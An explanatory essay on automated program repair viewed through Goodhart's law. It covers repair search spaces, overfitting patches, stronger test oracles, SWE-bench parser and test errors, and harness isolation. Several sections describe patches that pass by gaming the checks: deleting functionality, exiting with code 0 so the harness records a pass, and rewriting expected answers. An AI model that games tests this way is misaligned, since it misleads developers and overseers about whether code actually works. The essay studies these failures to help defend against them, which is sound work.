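For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24 bugs, no space contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any bug was four. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones.

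The standard space contained correct patches for 19 bugs. SPR's first plausible patch was correct for 11 of them, and Prophet's was correct for 15. Since the two tools had the same candidates and tests, the difference comes from the order in which they tried the candidates.

The table shows how a larger space can lead to fewer correct repairs, using Prophet's results for the bugs that had a correct patch in the space. Each run had a limit of 12 hours.

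| Search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | No patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

With SPR, the number of correct first patches fell from 11 in the standard space to 7 in the largest.

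Long and Rinard give two reasons for these losses. A larger space takes longer to test, and it contains more wrong patches that can pass the tests before the tool reaches the correct one. The middle rows of the table nearly separate these two causes. Richer conditions caused no timeouts, and all four lost bugs went to wrong patches. Raising the limit to 2,000 statements also lost four correct repairs, but mostly because the tool ran out of time. Only the wrong patches are a Goodhart failure, because a tool that runs out of time hasn't given anyone a bad patch.

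The php interpreter, which had 31 of the bugs, was an exception. Its plausible patches were typically only tens of times as common as correct ones, and for three bugs every plausible patch was correct. Long and Rinard attribute this to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the other programs have between 12 and 773. They are probably right, but php is a single program and may differ from the others in other ways. Even with this suite, richer conditions reduced Prophet's correct first patches for php from ten to seven.

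Ranking mattered most where the tests were weak. Long and Rinard imagined a developer who reads up to ten plausible patches for each bug and stops at the first correct one. In the standard search space, excluding php, this developer would find correct patches for 5 bugs by reading in Prophet's order and about 2 in random order. For php, the developer would find correct patches for 11 bugs in Prophet's order and about 10 in random order, because the tests had already removed most of the wrong patches.

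### Why the effect is mainly on extremal failures

Garrabrant suggests quantilisation and regularisation to counter extremal Goodhart. Both keep selection close to ordinary options, where the proxy was reliable. Restricting a repair search has much the same effect.

A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of ordinary options, so no kind of option can be more than 1/q times as common among its picks as among ordinary options. A repair tool would be a quantiliser if it drew candidate patches the way programmers write them and returned a random one that passes the tests, with q being the fraction that pass. If programmers special-case a test input in 1 patch in 10,000, and 1% of candidates pass, then at most 1 accepted patch in 100 is a special case. But if the bug is so hard that only 1 candidate in 10,000 passes, the limit rises to 100% and gives no protection. Prophet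 is not a quantiliser, because it takes the most probable passing patch rather than a random one, but the calculation suggests that imitating human fixes gives less protection on harder bugs.

Regularisation normally means accepting a slightly lower score for a simpler option. DirectFix gives up no score, because it considers only repairs that pass all the tests. These repairs all score the same, so it chooses the smallest.

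The anti-patterns also fit this account. In programs that people ordinarily write, the disappearance of an error message is decent evidence that someone has fixed its cause, but it is very weak evidence once a tool can delete the line that prints the message. The ban on deleting error and exit calls arguably also guards against causal Goodhart, since some tests check only the signals those calls produce. Keeping a tool out of the test files has a similar purpose.

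Regressional failures like patch B, by contrast, look like ordinary code, so a restriction reduces them only if it removes a larger share of the plausible wrong patches than of the correct ones. If it keeps a share c of the correct patches and a share w of the plausible wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that an accepted patch is correct by c ÷ w.

Long and Rinard's results include a case where this ratio was favourable. With 200 statements, Prophet found about 11,400 plausible patches in the space with richer conditions, 19 of them correct, and about 2,850 in the standard space, 25 of them correct. Programmers often write `<` and `>`, so removing them excludes both strange code and some ordinary-looking conditions that might pass by luck.

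A filter can make the remaining patches more likely to be correct while discarding most of the correct ones. Liu trained several classifiers to recognise wrong patches from their form, and tested them on 30 SPR patches, of which 8 were correct. The best one rejected 21 of the 22 wrong patches but also 6 of the 8 correct ones, so the ratio of correct to wrong patches rose from 8:22 to 2:1. Liu considered this impractical because correct patches are so hard to find. With only 8 correct patches in the test, these rates are very rough.

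Language models learn from a great deal of human code, so they probably favour ordinary-looking patches more strongly than Prophet does. Even so, many model-written patches in Wu and colleagues' audit passed the tests but failed a withheld evaluation. This is roughly what we would expect if this kind of restriction lets ordinary-looking mistakes through, although nobody sorted those failures by type.

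### Correct patches outside the space and wrong ones inside it

For the 45 bugs with no correct patch in any of the 16 spaces, ranking could only change which wrong patch came first. The best result for such a bug is no patch. In Tan and colleagues' evaluation, the rules left GenProg with no patch for four bugs and SPR with none for one. The SPR bug was in an image library, where the tool had previously used a trivial condition to disable a branch. With trivial conditions forbidden, SPR found no patch, and the correct repair was outside its space.

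A rule can also exclude a correct patch. GenProg lost one of its three correct patches because the right fix for a php bug was to delete an `if` statement, which the rule forbade. The tool returned a wrong patch instead.

A complete ban on constants copied from the tests would greatly weaken SPR, although it seems an easy way to block Patch A. SPR takes all the constants in its new conditions from failing runs. In one image-library bug, a check applied to files with two or more strips of data when it should have required at least three. SPR's correct patch adds a condition that excludes the value 2, which came from a failing test.

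Liu tried a narrower rule, which rejects a comparison with a number only if that number appears nowhere in the patched file or the files it includes. The rule removes a wrong patch that checks whether a string's length is 7, a value that came from a failing run. Liu combined this rule with bans on trivial conditions and early returns, and with a ranking that favours variables already in the condition. On nine bugs for which SPR found wrong patches first, the number of wrong patches ranked ahead of the correct one fell from 399 to 300. The rule about numbers removed 39 of them, more than any other measure. But the correct patch moved into first place for only one bug, and the ban on trivial conditions rejected the correct patch for another. Liu devised the rules after reading SPR's patches for the same benchmark, so they may do worse on new bugs.

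In the leap-year function, Liu's rule would remove patch A because 1900 does not appear in the code. The rule would allow the same special case in the Python interpreter's date code, which Liu quotes in another example, because that code subtracts 1900 from the year.

Patches B and C both satisfy the rule, since each compares remainders with 0, which the function already contains. Patch B adds one condition and patch C adds two, so a tool that prefers small edits will choose B. Patch B is wrong, but its form doesn't show this, so to reject it someone has to check what the function returns for a year such as 2000.

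## What does strengthening the oracle achieve, and against which variants?

Any suite that tests the year 2000 will reject patch B, so catching the patch depends largely on how likely a suite is to include such an input. Each test also needs a correct expected answer, which is often harder to supply than the input.

### How long a wrong patch survives random tests

Suppose a patch is wrong on a share e of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random, with repeats allowed. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − e, so the patch passes all of them with probability:

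(1 − e)^n

For patch B over the years 1601 to 2000, e is 1/400, so the patch has a 78% chance of passing 100 random tests and an 8% chance of passing 1,000. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 1,200 random tests, so it would be quicker to test all 400 years. Patch A is wrong for 1700 and 1800, which makes it a little easier to catch. It has a 61% chance of passing 100 random tests and a less than 1% chance of passing 1,000.

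Anyone who knows the 400-year rule would probably think of testing 2000, so one well-chosen test can do more than a thousand random ones.

Random tests also remove the worst patches first. Suppose half of the wrong patches fail on 10% of inputs and the other half on 0.1%. The first 100 tests remove nearly all of the first group but only a tenth of the second, which leaves 45% of the wrong patches. After another 900 tests, 18% still remain. The share of wrong patches accepted in the odds calculation therefore falls quickly at first and then slowly.

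A test can reach a faulty input without detecting the fault. If each test reaches a faulty input with probability e, and its assertion then detects the wrong result with probability d, the patch survives n tests with probability (1 − e × d)^n. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a patch that makes a chart-drawing function return before it draws anything. The tests check only that the function throws no exception, so d is zero and the patch would pass any number of similar tests.

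### Adding a hundred tests, then a thousand

In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues measured the effect of larger test suites, using the benchmark of student programs that Smith and colleagues had used. They extended the instructor's tests with every input in a small range. For the task of finding the median of three numbers, one suite added all 125 triples of whole numbers from −2 to 2, and a larger one added all 1,000 triples from −5 to 4. They took the expected answers from reference solutions.

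They then ran several repair tools with each suite. To judge the patches, they wrote a formal specification of each assignment and used Pex, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, to search for inputs on which the patched program violates the specification. Pex can miss faults, so the counts of correct patches may be slightly too high. The table gives the results for Angelix and for Nopol, a tool that uses a solver to repair conditions in Java programs.

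| Suite used for the repair | Nopol: patches | Nopol: correct | Angelix: patches | Angelix: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor's tests | 29 | 6 | 81 | 17 |
| With about 100 more | 8 | 6 | 28 | 23 |
| With about 1,000 more | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The first hundred or so extra tests raised the proportion of correct patches from 21% to 75% for Nopol and from 21% to 82% for Angelix. Angelix also found more correct patches, because the extra tests guided its search. On the assignment to find the smallest of four numbers, all 31 of its original patches were wrong, but with the extra tests it produced nine patches, all correct.

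Increasing the extra tests from a hundred to a thousand did not help Nopol. Its two remaining wrong patches were for an assignment to split a number into digits. They passed a test for every integer from −512 to 511, so they presumably fail on longer numbers. A single test with a long number might have rejected both.

With the larger suite, Angelix exceeded its one-hour limit on 122 of 232 programs, compared with 16 when it used the instructor's tests alone. GenProg had produced 281 patches with the instructor's tests, 18 of them correct, but with either larger suite it ran out of time on all 1,143 programs. These losses occurred because the tools had to run the whole suite during the search and ran out of time, not because the new tests rejected correct patches. Running the extra tests only on finished patches avoids most of the delay, but also gives up the guidance during the search that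 helped Angelix.

### Where the expected answers come from

A faulty program in real use seldom comes with a reference solution. Software can generate thousands of test inputs, but someone or something still has to supply the correct output for each. Testing researchers call this the oracle problem. A common workaround is to run the current program and record its outputs as the expected ones.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an `add` function that wrongly subtracts when its first number is 10. A test recorded from this function for 5 and 5 correctly expects 10, but one recorded for 10 and 8 expects 2 instead of 18. Any patch that passes a generated suite containing the second kind of test is wrong.

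The same problem arises with the leap-year function. The unpatched version returns true for 2000, which is right, and a test that records this answer rejects patch B, as it should. It also returns true for 2100, which is wrong, and a test that records that answer rejects patch C, the correct one, and accepts patch A.

One method Yu and colleagues tried in 2017 lists all the patches that pass the programmers' own tests and picks the one that fails the fewest recorded tests. For the leap-year function, it would tend to pick patch A, because A changes the answer for only one year. In their experiments, generated tests often changed which patch the tool returned but had little effect on whether that patch was correct.

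In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) tested their second method, UnsatGuided, with Nopol, and it does better at part of the problem. Nopol first finds a patch using the programmers' tests. A test generator, EvoSuite, then writes tests for the files that the patch touches, using the faulty program's outputs as the expected results. UnsatGuided adds these tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each. It keeps a test if Nopol can still find a patch within twice its original time. Otherwise it drops the test, on the assumption that the test contradicts the programmers' tests and probably passes only if the fault remains.

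Whether a contradiction appears depends on which patches the tool can write. A tool that can write patch A can satisfy the wrong test for 2100 along with the three original tests, so UnsatGuided would keep the wrong test. If the tool could write only patches like B and C, it would find no patch that passes all four tests, and UnsatGuided would drop the wrong one.

Yu and colleagues distinguish two ways for a patch to overfit. In incomplete fixing, some of the inputs that were wrong before the patch are still wrong, as with patch A. In regression introduction, the patch breaks inputs that were right, as patch B breaks 2000. (Despite the name, regression introduction has nothing to do with regressional Goodhart, although patch B happens to be an example of both.)

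Nopol produced patches for 42 of 224 real Java bugs from the Defects4J benchmark, and only two were correct. UnsatGuided reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 patches that had shown them, and worsened them for two other bugs. It had almost no net effect on incomplete fixing, which improved for two bugs and worsened for two. This is because the answers recorded from the buggy program are right wherever it already worked and wrong wherever it didn't, so they can protect correct behaviour but contain no information about how the faulty part should behave.

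Seventeen bugs had tests that required the faulty behavior. UnsatGuided removed all of these tests for only four of the bugs and removed none for 11. For every bug where some remained, Nopol's first patch had already left some faulty inputs unfixed, so the programmers' tests were too weak to produce a contradiction with the remaining tests.

The improvement in regressions is probably somewhat overstated, because EvoSuite generated both the tests that guided the repair and the tests that measured the improvement. Fourteen of Nopol's wrong patches passed all of its tests, including one for a charting library that passed 3,012. The survival formula doesn't apply to that patch, because the tests were not drawn at random from the inputs that users would supply. If they had been, the patch would be very unlikely to be wrong on more than about 0.1% of inputs. When Yu and colleagues inspected one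 changed patch for each bug, UnsatGuided had turned one wrong patch into a correct one, which raised the number of correct patches from two to three out of 42.

### Checks that need no expected answer

Some checks avoid the oracle problem by looking for behaviour that is almost always wrong. Opad, a tool for C programs, runs a patched program on many generated inputs and checks for new crashes and memory errors. According to Wu and colleagues, it rejected 321 of 427 patches labelled as overfitting. When Opad's developers built it into SPR, SPR correctly repaired only one more bug, since it must still find a correct patch after rejecting a wrong one.

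Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad's check to Java by treating any new exception as a failure. With up to 20 generated tests per patch, it rejected none of 110 wrong patches, and with up to 50 it rejected three. Java already prevents many of the memory errors that the check finds in C. A check of this kind would accept patches A and B in any language, because they give wrong answers about leap years without crashing.

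Another source of checks is static analysis, which examines code without running it. Al-Bataineh, Grishina and Moonen (2021), in *Towards More Reliable Automated Program Repair by Integrating Static Analysis Techniques*, propose making repair tools satisfy the rules that bug detectors use. For example, when x is positive, x + y exceeds the largest storable integer exactly when y is greater than that integer minus x. Such a rule covers every possible input, so a patch with that fault cannot pass by luck. But each rule covers only one kind of fault, and someone has to write it correctly. As printed, their rule for multiplication reports an underflow for −2 × 3, so a tool that followed it would reject correct code.

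PATCH-SIM, the method that Xiong and colleagues developed, compares how a program runs before and after a patch. A correct patch should greatly change the run of a failing test, because the program was doing something wrong there, but should hardly change the run of a passing one. PATCH-SIM records the sequence of statements that each test executes and calculates:

distance = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer run)

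The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence you can get from both runs by only deleting statements. Identical runs have a distance of 0, and runs with no statements in common have a distance of 1. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the largest distance on the passing tests is at least 0.25, or at least as large as the average distance on the failing tests. It rejects the patch that stops the charting library from drawing, because one passing test drew a chart before the patch and now skips the drawing code.

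To use new inputs as well, PATCH-SIM must predict whether the original program handled each one correctly. It finds the existing test whose run is most similar and gives the input that test's result. This method, called TEST-SIM, doesn't solve the oracle problem, because a new input that triggers an unfamiliar fault will not resemble the known failures.

On 139 patches from Java repair tools, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of the 29 correct ones. This raised the share of correct patches among those accepted from 21% to 38%. It still rejected 54 of the wrong patches without any generated inputs, so most of the gain came from examining the existing tests more closely. In the survival formula, PATCH-SIM mainly raised d.

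A limit on edit size would have done worse. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a limit strict enough to reject the same share of wrong patches would also reject two-thirds of the correct ones. They note that edit size could still help rank the patches for a single bug, which is how DirectFix uses it.

They also applied the anti-patterns of Tan and colleagues to the same 139 patches. These rules rejected 27 wrong patches, 14 of which PATCH-SIM had missed, and one correct patch.

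### Comparing a patch with a known fix

Once developers have fixed a bug, their version can supply the expected outputs for new tests. DiffTGen, a tool by Xin and Reiss, looks for inputs on which a patched program behaves differently from a reference version. A person or another oracle then decides whether the difference is a fault. Wu and colleagues report that DiffTGen found such faults in 39 of 79 suspect patches. The other 40 may be correct, or DiffTGen may have failed to generate an input that exposes the fault.

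Random testing with ground truth, which Ye, Martinez and Monperrus evaluated in 2021, generates tests and compares a patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix. Wu and colleagues report that it detected 274 of 381 patches that earlier studies had labelled as overfitting, while DiffTGen detected 143. The two tools used different time limits and handled errors differently, so the gap can't be attributed to any one feature.

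The method also flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier studies had labelled correct. On closer inspection, ten of the 16 were incorrect and six were correct. The six false alarms arose partly because some generated inputs broke the program's stated requirements, and partly because the developers' fix had imperfections or optimisations. A difference from the developers' fix is therefore a reason to investigate a patch but doesn't prove the patch wrong.

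These methods are useful for checking benchmarks and published results, but they can't help with an unfixed bug, because no reference fix exists yet. People can review patches for such a bug, but they also make mistakes. Yu and colleagues re-examined five Nopol patches that an earlier study had judged correct by hand. Three failed generated tests, and a second inspection confirmed that they were wrong. In another study, described by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62%.

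### When a stronger oracle rejects correct patches

A check that rejects many wrong patches may still do little good if it also rejects many correct ones.

PATCH-SIM kept all 29 correct patches from repair tools, but when Xiong and colleagues ran it on 194 of the developers' own fixes in Defects4J, it rejected 16 (8%). Six of these substantially changed the behaviour of passing tests. The other ten left behaviour almost unchanged but used different statements to produce it, for example by calling another method that does the same job.

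The leap-year function is an extreme case because it consists of a single return statement. A patch to its condition changes the execution path of a failing test no more than that of a passing test, so PATCH-SIM's rule, applied literally, would reject all three patches, including the correct one.

Generated tests can also be too strict when they depend on details of one particular fix, because a patch that solves the problem differently may fail them. SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, uses the developers' fixes to help write new tests. Wu and colleagues report that the team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a new test depended on details of the developers' fix. The team revised or removed these tests before its main evaluation, in which the strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed. We cannot tell from the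 count of 53 tasks how many correct patches the faulty tests would have rejected.

The benchmark's original tests have similar problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which models had given inconsistent results over repeated runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found some tests that accept only one implementation and others that check for things the problem description doesn't mention. The audit is good evidence that such faults exist, but Wu and colleagues point out that the rate among these 138 tasks can't be extended to all 500 in the benchmark.

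The developers of Agentless, a repair system based on language models, inspected all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. They judged that 10% of the problem descriptions lacked information a solver needed, such as a required name or an exact string. Even a highly skilled solver could not reliably produce a name that the description leaves out.

Filtering with generated tests can discard most of the good fixes. In SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce reported bugs, researchers used such tests to select among generated fixes. Of the fixes the filter kept, 47.8% passed the benchmark's evaluation, but it kept only 20% of the fixes that would have passed. This may be acceptable when a tool produces many correct patches for each bug, but Long and Rinard found that most repairable bugs in their search spaces had only one correct patch.

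A more demanding benchmark, SWEPatchTest, measures whether a generated suite can tell correct patches from wrong ones. With the best configuration, the generated tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of its 619 tasks. They also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong on only 9% of tasks. Wu and colleagues caution that the 9% figure depends on how many patches are sampled, since a single misjudged patch makes a task count as a failure. The labels also come from the original benchmarks' tests, which themselves misjudge some patches. Even so, reproducing a known bug is much easier than judging unfamiliar fixes.

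### Why more tests mainly reduce regressional failures

Patch B passed the original tests through sampling luck. Adding tests from a suitable source makes such luck less likely. The variance of a patch's score on n random tests is e(1 − e)/n, so using four times as many tests cuts the variance to a quarter.

In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, an option that scored 4 points above average was on average 3 points better. With a quarter of the noise, it would be about 3.7 points better.

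Adding tests reduces only the noise that comes from drawing too few of them. If a tester always chooses years from a list that leaves out century years, a thousand tests are no better than ten at revealing mistakes in how the program handles those years. Garrabrant's suggestion of a second proxy with independent error is more useful here, because a second tester who works from the written rule may think of the year 2000.

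A wider search partly undoes the benefit of more tests. If a tool considers N wrong patches like B, about N × (1 − e)^n of them survive. If N grows tenfold, keeping the number of survivors the same takes about 920 extra random tests, because (1 − 1/400)^920 is about one tenth. This gives a rough idea of how much extra testing is needed to offset permitting more kinds of edits, although the result for a tool that stops at its first plausible patch also depends on the order in which it tries patches.

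More tests of the same kind do much less against the charting patch, which is a fairly clear extremal case. In programs people ordinarily write, a drawing function that finishes without an exception has probably drawn something. But jKali, the tool that made this patch, can only remove functionality, so finishing without an exception is almost no evidence that a function it has patched still draws anything. The patch would pass any number of further tests that check only for exceptions. A test that compares the finished picture with the correct one would reject it, and PATCH-SIM's comparison of paths does reject it.

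A larger suite of ordinary tests can still catch some extremal failures, because strange patches can fail on many everyday inputs. Patch A contains odd code, but it is wrong for ordinary years such as 1700 and 1800, and random tests reject it more often than they reject B. Extra tests are weakest against patches that exploit something the assertions never check. So a stronger oracle reduces regressional failures fairly dependably, but reduces extremal ones only if its checks detect the effects of what is unusual about the patch.

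### Checkers that do worse on unfamiliar patches

Checks that rely on similarity or learned patterns are also proxies for correctness, and their developers tested them on particular kinds of patch. Jun Yang and colleagues (2023) re-evaluated nine methods for checking patches on 1,988 plausible patches from the repair tool PraPR, of which 83 were correct and the rest were overfitting. Wu and colleagues report that similarity heuristics and learned classifiers did worse on these patches than on those in earlier studies. Methods that run the program also rejected some correct patches with complex edits.

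PATCH-SIM could handle only some of the PraPR patches. Of those, it rejected 210 of 493 wrong ones and three of ten correct ones. This improved the odds of a correct patch by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with about 2.3 in the original evaluation, and hardly justifies running it. The 1.2 figure is very uncertain because it depends on only ten correct patches, but the share of wrong patches rejected also fell, from 56% to 43%, and that comparison is based on hundreds of patches.

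The decline resembles the form of extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. A small change in the passing tests' runs was decent evidence of correctness among the patches Xiong and colleagues collected, and weaker evidence elsewhere. The match is inexact because the decline came from using a different repair tool, PraPR, whose patches nobody had selected for their PATCH-SIM scores. Searching for patches with good PATCH-SIM scores could make the decline worse, since the search might find patches that barely alter the recorded paths yet give wrong answers. The small reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiment failed in much the same way once selection had moved far enough from its training data.

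Wu and colleagues therefore want any such checker tested again before people rely on it for coding agents, whose patches may span several files. Older checkers learned or set their thresholds on much smaller edits. An ordinary assertion about the year 2000 doesn't have this problem, because its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote the patch. It does need protection from the patch, because a patch that can rewrite the expected answers can pass any number of tests.

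## Can a patch raise its test score without improving the program?

Garrabrant thought that if you want an algorithm that does well on random inputs, picking one by its results on some test inputs is safe from causal Goodhart. Picking an algorithm doesn't change how well it performs. You may pick one that was merely lucky, but you haven't raised its score in a way that doesn't serve the goal.

The argument holds only if the algorithms can't affect the measurement. A repair tool seems to make this kind of choice when it picks a patch by its test results, but a candidate patch is code that the tests have to run, often in the same process as the code that reports the verdict.

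Suppose the harness for the leap-year function runs all three tests in one process and counts them as passed if the process ends with exit code 0, the conventional code for success. Patch E replaces the body of the function with an instruction to exit with that code. When the first test calls the function, the process ends and the harness records all three tests as passed. The function no longer returns an answer for any year. Unlike patch D, patch E does not change the test file.

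Patch E fits the causal label even though the tool only selects among candidates, because each candidate is a change to a running system and patch E's change interferes with the test verdict. You could also call patch E extremal, since hardly anyone would write it, but the causal label is more useful here because it points to the path from patch to verdict that someone has to block.

### What happened when researchers reran 588 patches

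Something very like patch E turned up in published research. Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair (which searches at random) and AE (which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice). They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the tool's own test suite and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Since these tools are supposed to accept only plausible patches, every patch should have passed.

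| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported as fixed | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For RSRepair, they examined only the first five patches for each bug.

All 304 of GenProg's implausible patches were for either the php interpreter or libtiff, a library for handling images. All 63 patches for other programs passed.

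The php developers wrote their test script in php, and GenProg's harness ran it on the patched interpreter, so the program under repair was running its own tests. The harness checked only the script's exit code and ignored the part of the process's status that records a crash. It therefore accepted patches that passed all the tests, but also patches that made the script exit early with code 0 or crash. The slides for Qi, Long and colleagues' 2015 talk, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, give one accepted patch as `main(){ exit(0); }`, an interpreter that exits as soon as it starts.

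Of GenProg's 196 php patches, 167 were implausible. (One sentence in the paper gives 138, but only 167 fits its totals.) Long and Rinard credited php's test suite, by far the largest among the programs they studied, with removing most wrong patches, but a large suite doesn't help if the harness misreports its results.

The problem with libtiff was simpler. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 check only that the tool under test exits with code 0, without checking the image. GenProg produced 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong output. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy. As they understood it, libtiff's developers wrote these scripts, which may be adequate for people trying to write a working image library.

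The benchmark's maintainers, Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, largely accept the criticism of the tests. On their website, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, they call libtiff's suite "particularly weak" and thank Qi and colleagues for studying the problem. They say they relied on the original developers' tests because they didn't know enough to capture those developers' intentions perfectly. They add that the replacement harnesses contain checks based on Qi and colleagues' own view of what the programs should do. This caution is reasonable for libtiff, where someone has to decide which properties of an image matter, but it hardly applies to an interpreter that exits immediately.

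### A tool that only deletes

Most of the patches that did pass their tests were wrong too. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, and the patch removed the feature. One patch left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress any non-empty file. Another removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that had let remote attackers run their own code.

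Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a `return`, or deletes a statement. (jKali, which produced the patch that stopped a chart from drawing, is a Java version.) Kali considers fewer than 1,700 patches per bug, whereas the earlier tools' search spaces seem to have held tens of thousands. On the same 105 bugs, with a corrected harness, it found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for three, at least as many of each as any of the three earlier tools.

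The faulty harness could have put GenProg at a disadvantage in this comparison by stopping its search at a bad patch before it reached a plausible one. Qi and colleagues checked this by rerunning GenProg. They corrected the harness, made the libtiff scripts check the images or their metadata, and added tests that exposed the known wrong patches. They then repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch, using the same random seeds. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong, for two bugs that already had plausible patches. It found no patches for the 37 bugs where it had previously produced only implausible ones. After Qi and colleagues added two more tests, it found no patches for the other two bugs either.

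They suggest that GenProg's search space may not contain correct patches for these bugs, or that its search may be too poorly guided to find them. Most of the bugs have only one failing test, so the unpatched program scores just one test less than a finished patch, and the score gives the search almost no guidance.

Kali's patches are mostly wrong as repairs, but they can still be useful because they often identify the line that the developers later changed. They don't interfere with how the harness decides whether a test passes, and with the corrected harness they give the right output on every test. Many wrong patches can therefore pass even when the harness is sound. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs, but for 24 of those bugs none of the patches was correct.

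### Which step did the patch change?

A program is scored in several steps: it produces an output, a test compares that output with the expected answer, the process ends with an exit code, and the harness records a verdict. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal interventions by where they occur. Their diagrams fit the php and libtiff cases fairly well, although the match is an inference.

The php patch that exits immediately is metric manipulation. The test script was supposed to judge the interpreter and report the result through its exit code, but the patch supplied the exit code itself. A patch that crashes the interpreter is closer to the shared-cause diagram. The interpreter affects both the program's behaviour and how the test script runs, so the same change makes the program worse and raises its score.

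With libtiff, the patch intervenes on an intermediate step. Normally, a tool that can't process an image detects the problem and returns a non-zero exit code, so the exit code carries some information about the image. If a patch deletes the check that detects the problem, the exit code is 0 whatever happens to the image, and the test script correctly reports a 0.

The two cases need different fixes. Running php's test script on an unpatched interpreter would stop a patched one from ending the script early. The libtiff patches never interfered with the test scripts, so running those scripts on a separate machine would not help. The scripts would have to check the image.

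### Wrong verdicts that are only measurement error

Some false passes aren't Goodhart effects. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for cases where optimisation causes the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. But a harness can wrongly pass patches that nobody selected using its test results.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found errors in how SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, reads test results. SWE-bench saves the output of a test run as a text log, and a program called a parser extracts each test's name and result. In one task from Django, a web framework, the log entry for one test ran over two lines, and the parser mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for the test's name. If the parser gets a test's name wrong in this way, a failure of that test may not count against the patch.

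Correcting the parser changed the recorded test lists for 164 of the 300 Lite tasks and 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. It also exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that the benchmark had counted as passing. Yu and colleagues separately wrote new tests, which caught 170 wrong patches in Lite and 92 in Verified. Together, the corrected parser and the new tests caught 176 wrong patches in Lite and 169 in Verified, so the new tests caught 58 of the parser's 64 in Lite but only 2 of its 79 in Verified.

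The new tests addressed gaps in what the suites checked, whereas the parser misreported the results of tests that had already run. The parser's mistakes are simply measurement error, because the coding agents wrote their patches without seeing the results it reported.

Such errors can still cause a Goodhart effect later, when someone selects an agent by its score. On the Verified leaderboard of December 2024, an agent from Amazon led with 55.0%, and another, devlo, was second with 54.2%. Corrections to the tests and the parser removed seven of Amazon's passes and three of devlo's, which left both at 53.6%. Anyone who chose the leader for its original score was therefore selecting partly for errors in its favour, which is regressional Goodhart with agents rather than patches as the options.

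The php test harness was faulty before any repair tool used it, but the repair search selected patches based on its wrong results. Developers seldom keep a version of php that crashes on its own test script, so counting a crash as a pass would normally do little harm. A repair tool, however, tries a great many broken versions, and this harness passed some of them as repaired.

### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

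In the earlier survival formula, (1 − e × d)^n, d is the chance that an assertion detects a wrong result. If a patch sets its own test verdict, d is zero, so the patch passes however many tests are run.

If a share s of the wrong candidates can do this, and the others all have the same e and d, then:

share of wrong candidates accepted = s + (1 − s) × (1 − e × d)^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving s. Take the earlier search through 10,000 candidates, in which 2 correct patches and about 100 wrong ones passed. Suppose 10 of the 100 passed in the same way as patch E. Even if stronger tests reject all of the other 90, only 2 of the 12 accepted patches (17%) are correct. Adding more tests that report through the same exit code can't raise that share, because the 10 remaining wrong patches control the exit code.

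### What would have to be separate

Neither a ban on editing test files nor a comparison of outputs is enough by itself. The ban stops patch D but not patch E, which edits only the function that the tool is supposed to repair. Comparing outputs stops patch E, because it gives no answer, but not patch D, which has changed the expected answer. Putting the tests on another machine doesn't stop patch E if that machine still reads only an exit code that the patched function can set.

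It is safer to let the patch change only the program's own files and to keep the original tests and harness where the patch can't alter them. The harness runs the patched program as a separate process, gives it the year 1900, and compares the program's answer with its own copy of the right one. It treats a crash or a missing answer as a failure. Patches D and E then fail, while A and B still pass.

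If the tool is not allowed to change tests, it cannot make the correct patch when the program is right and the test is wrong.

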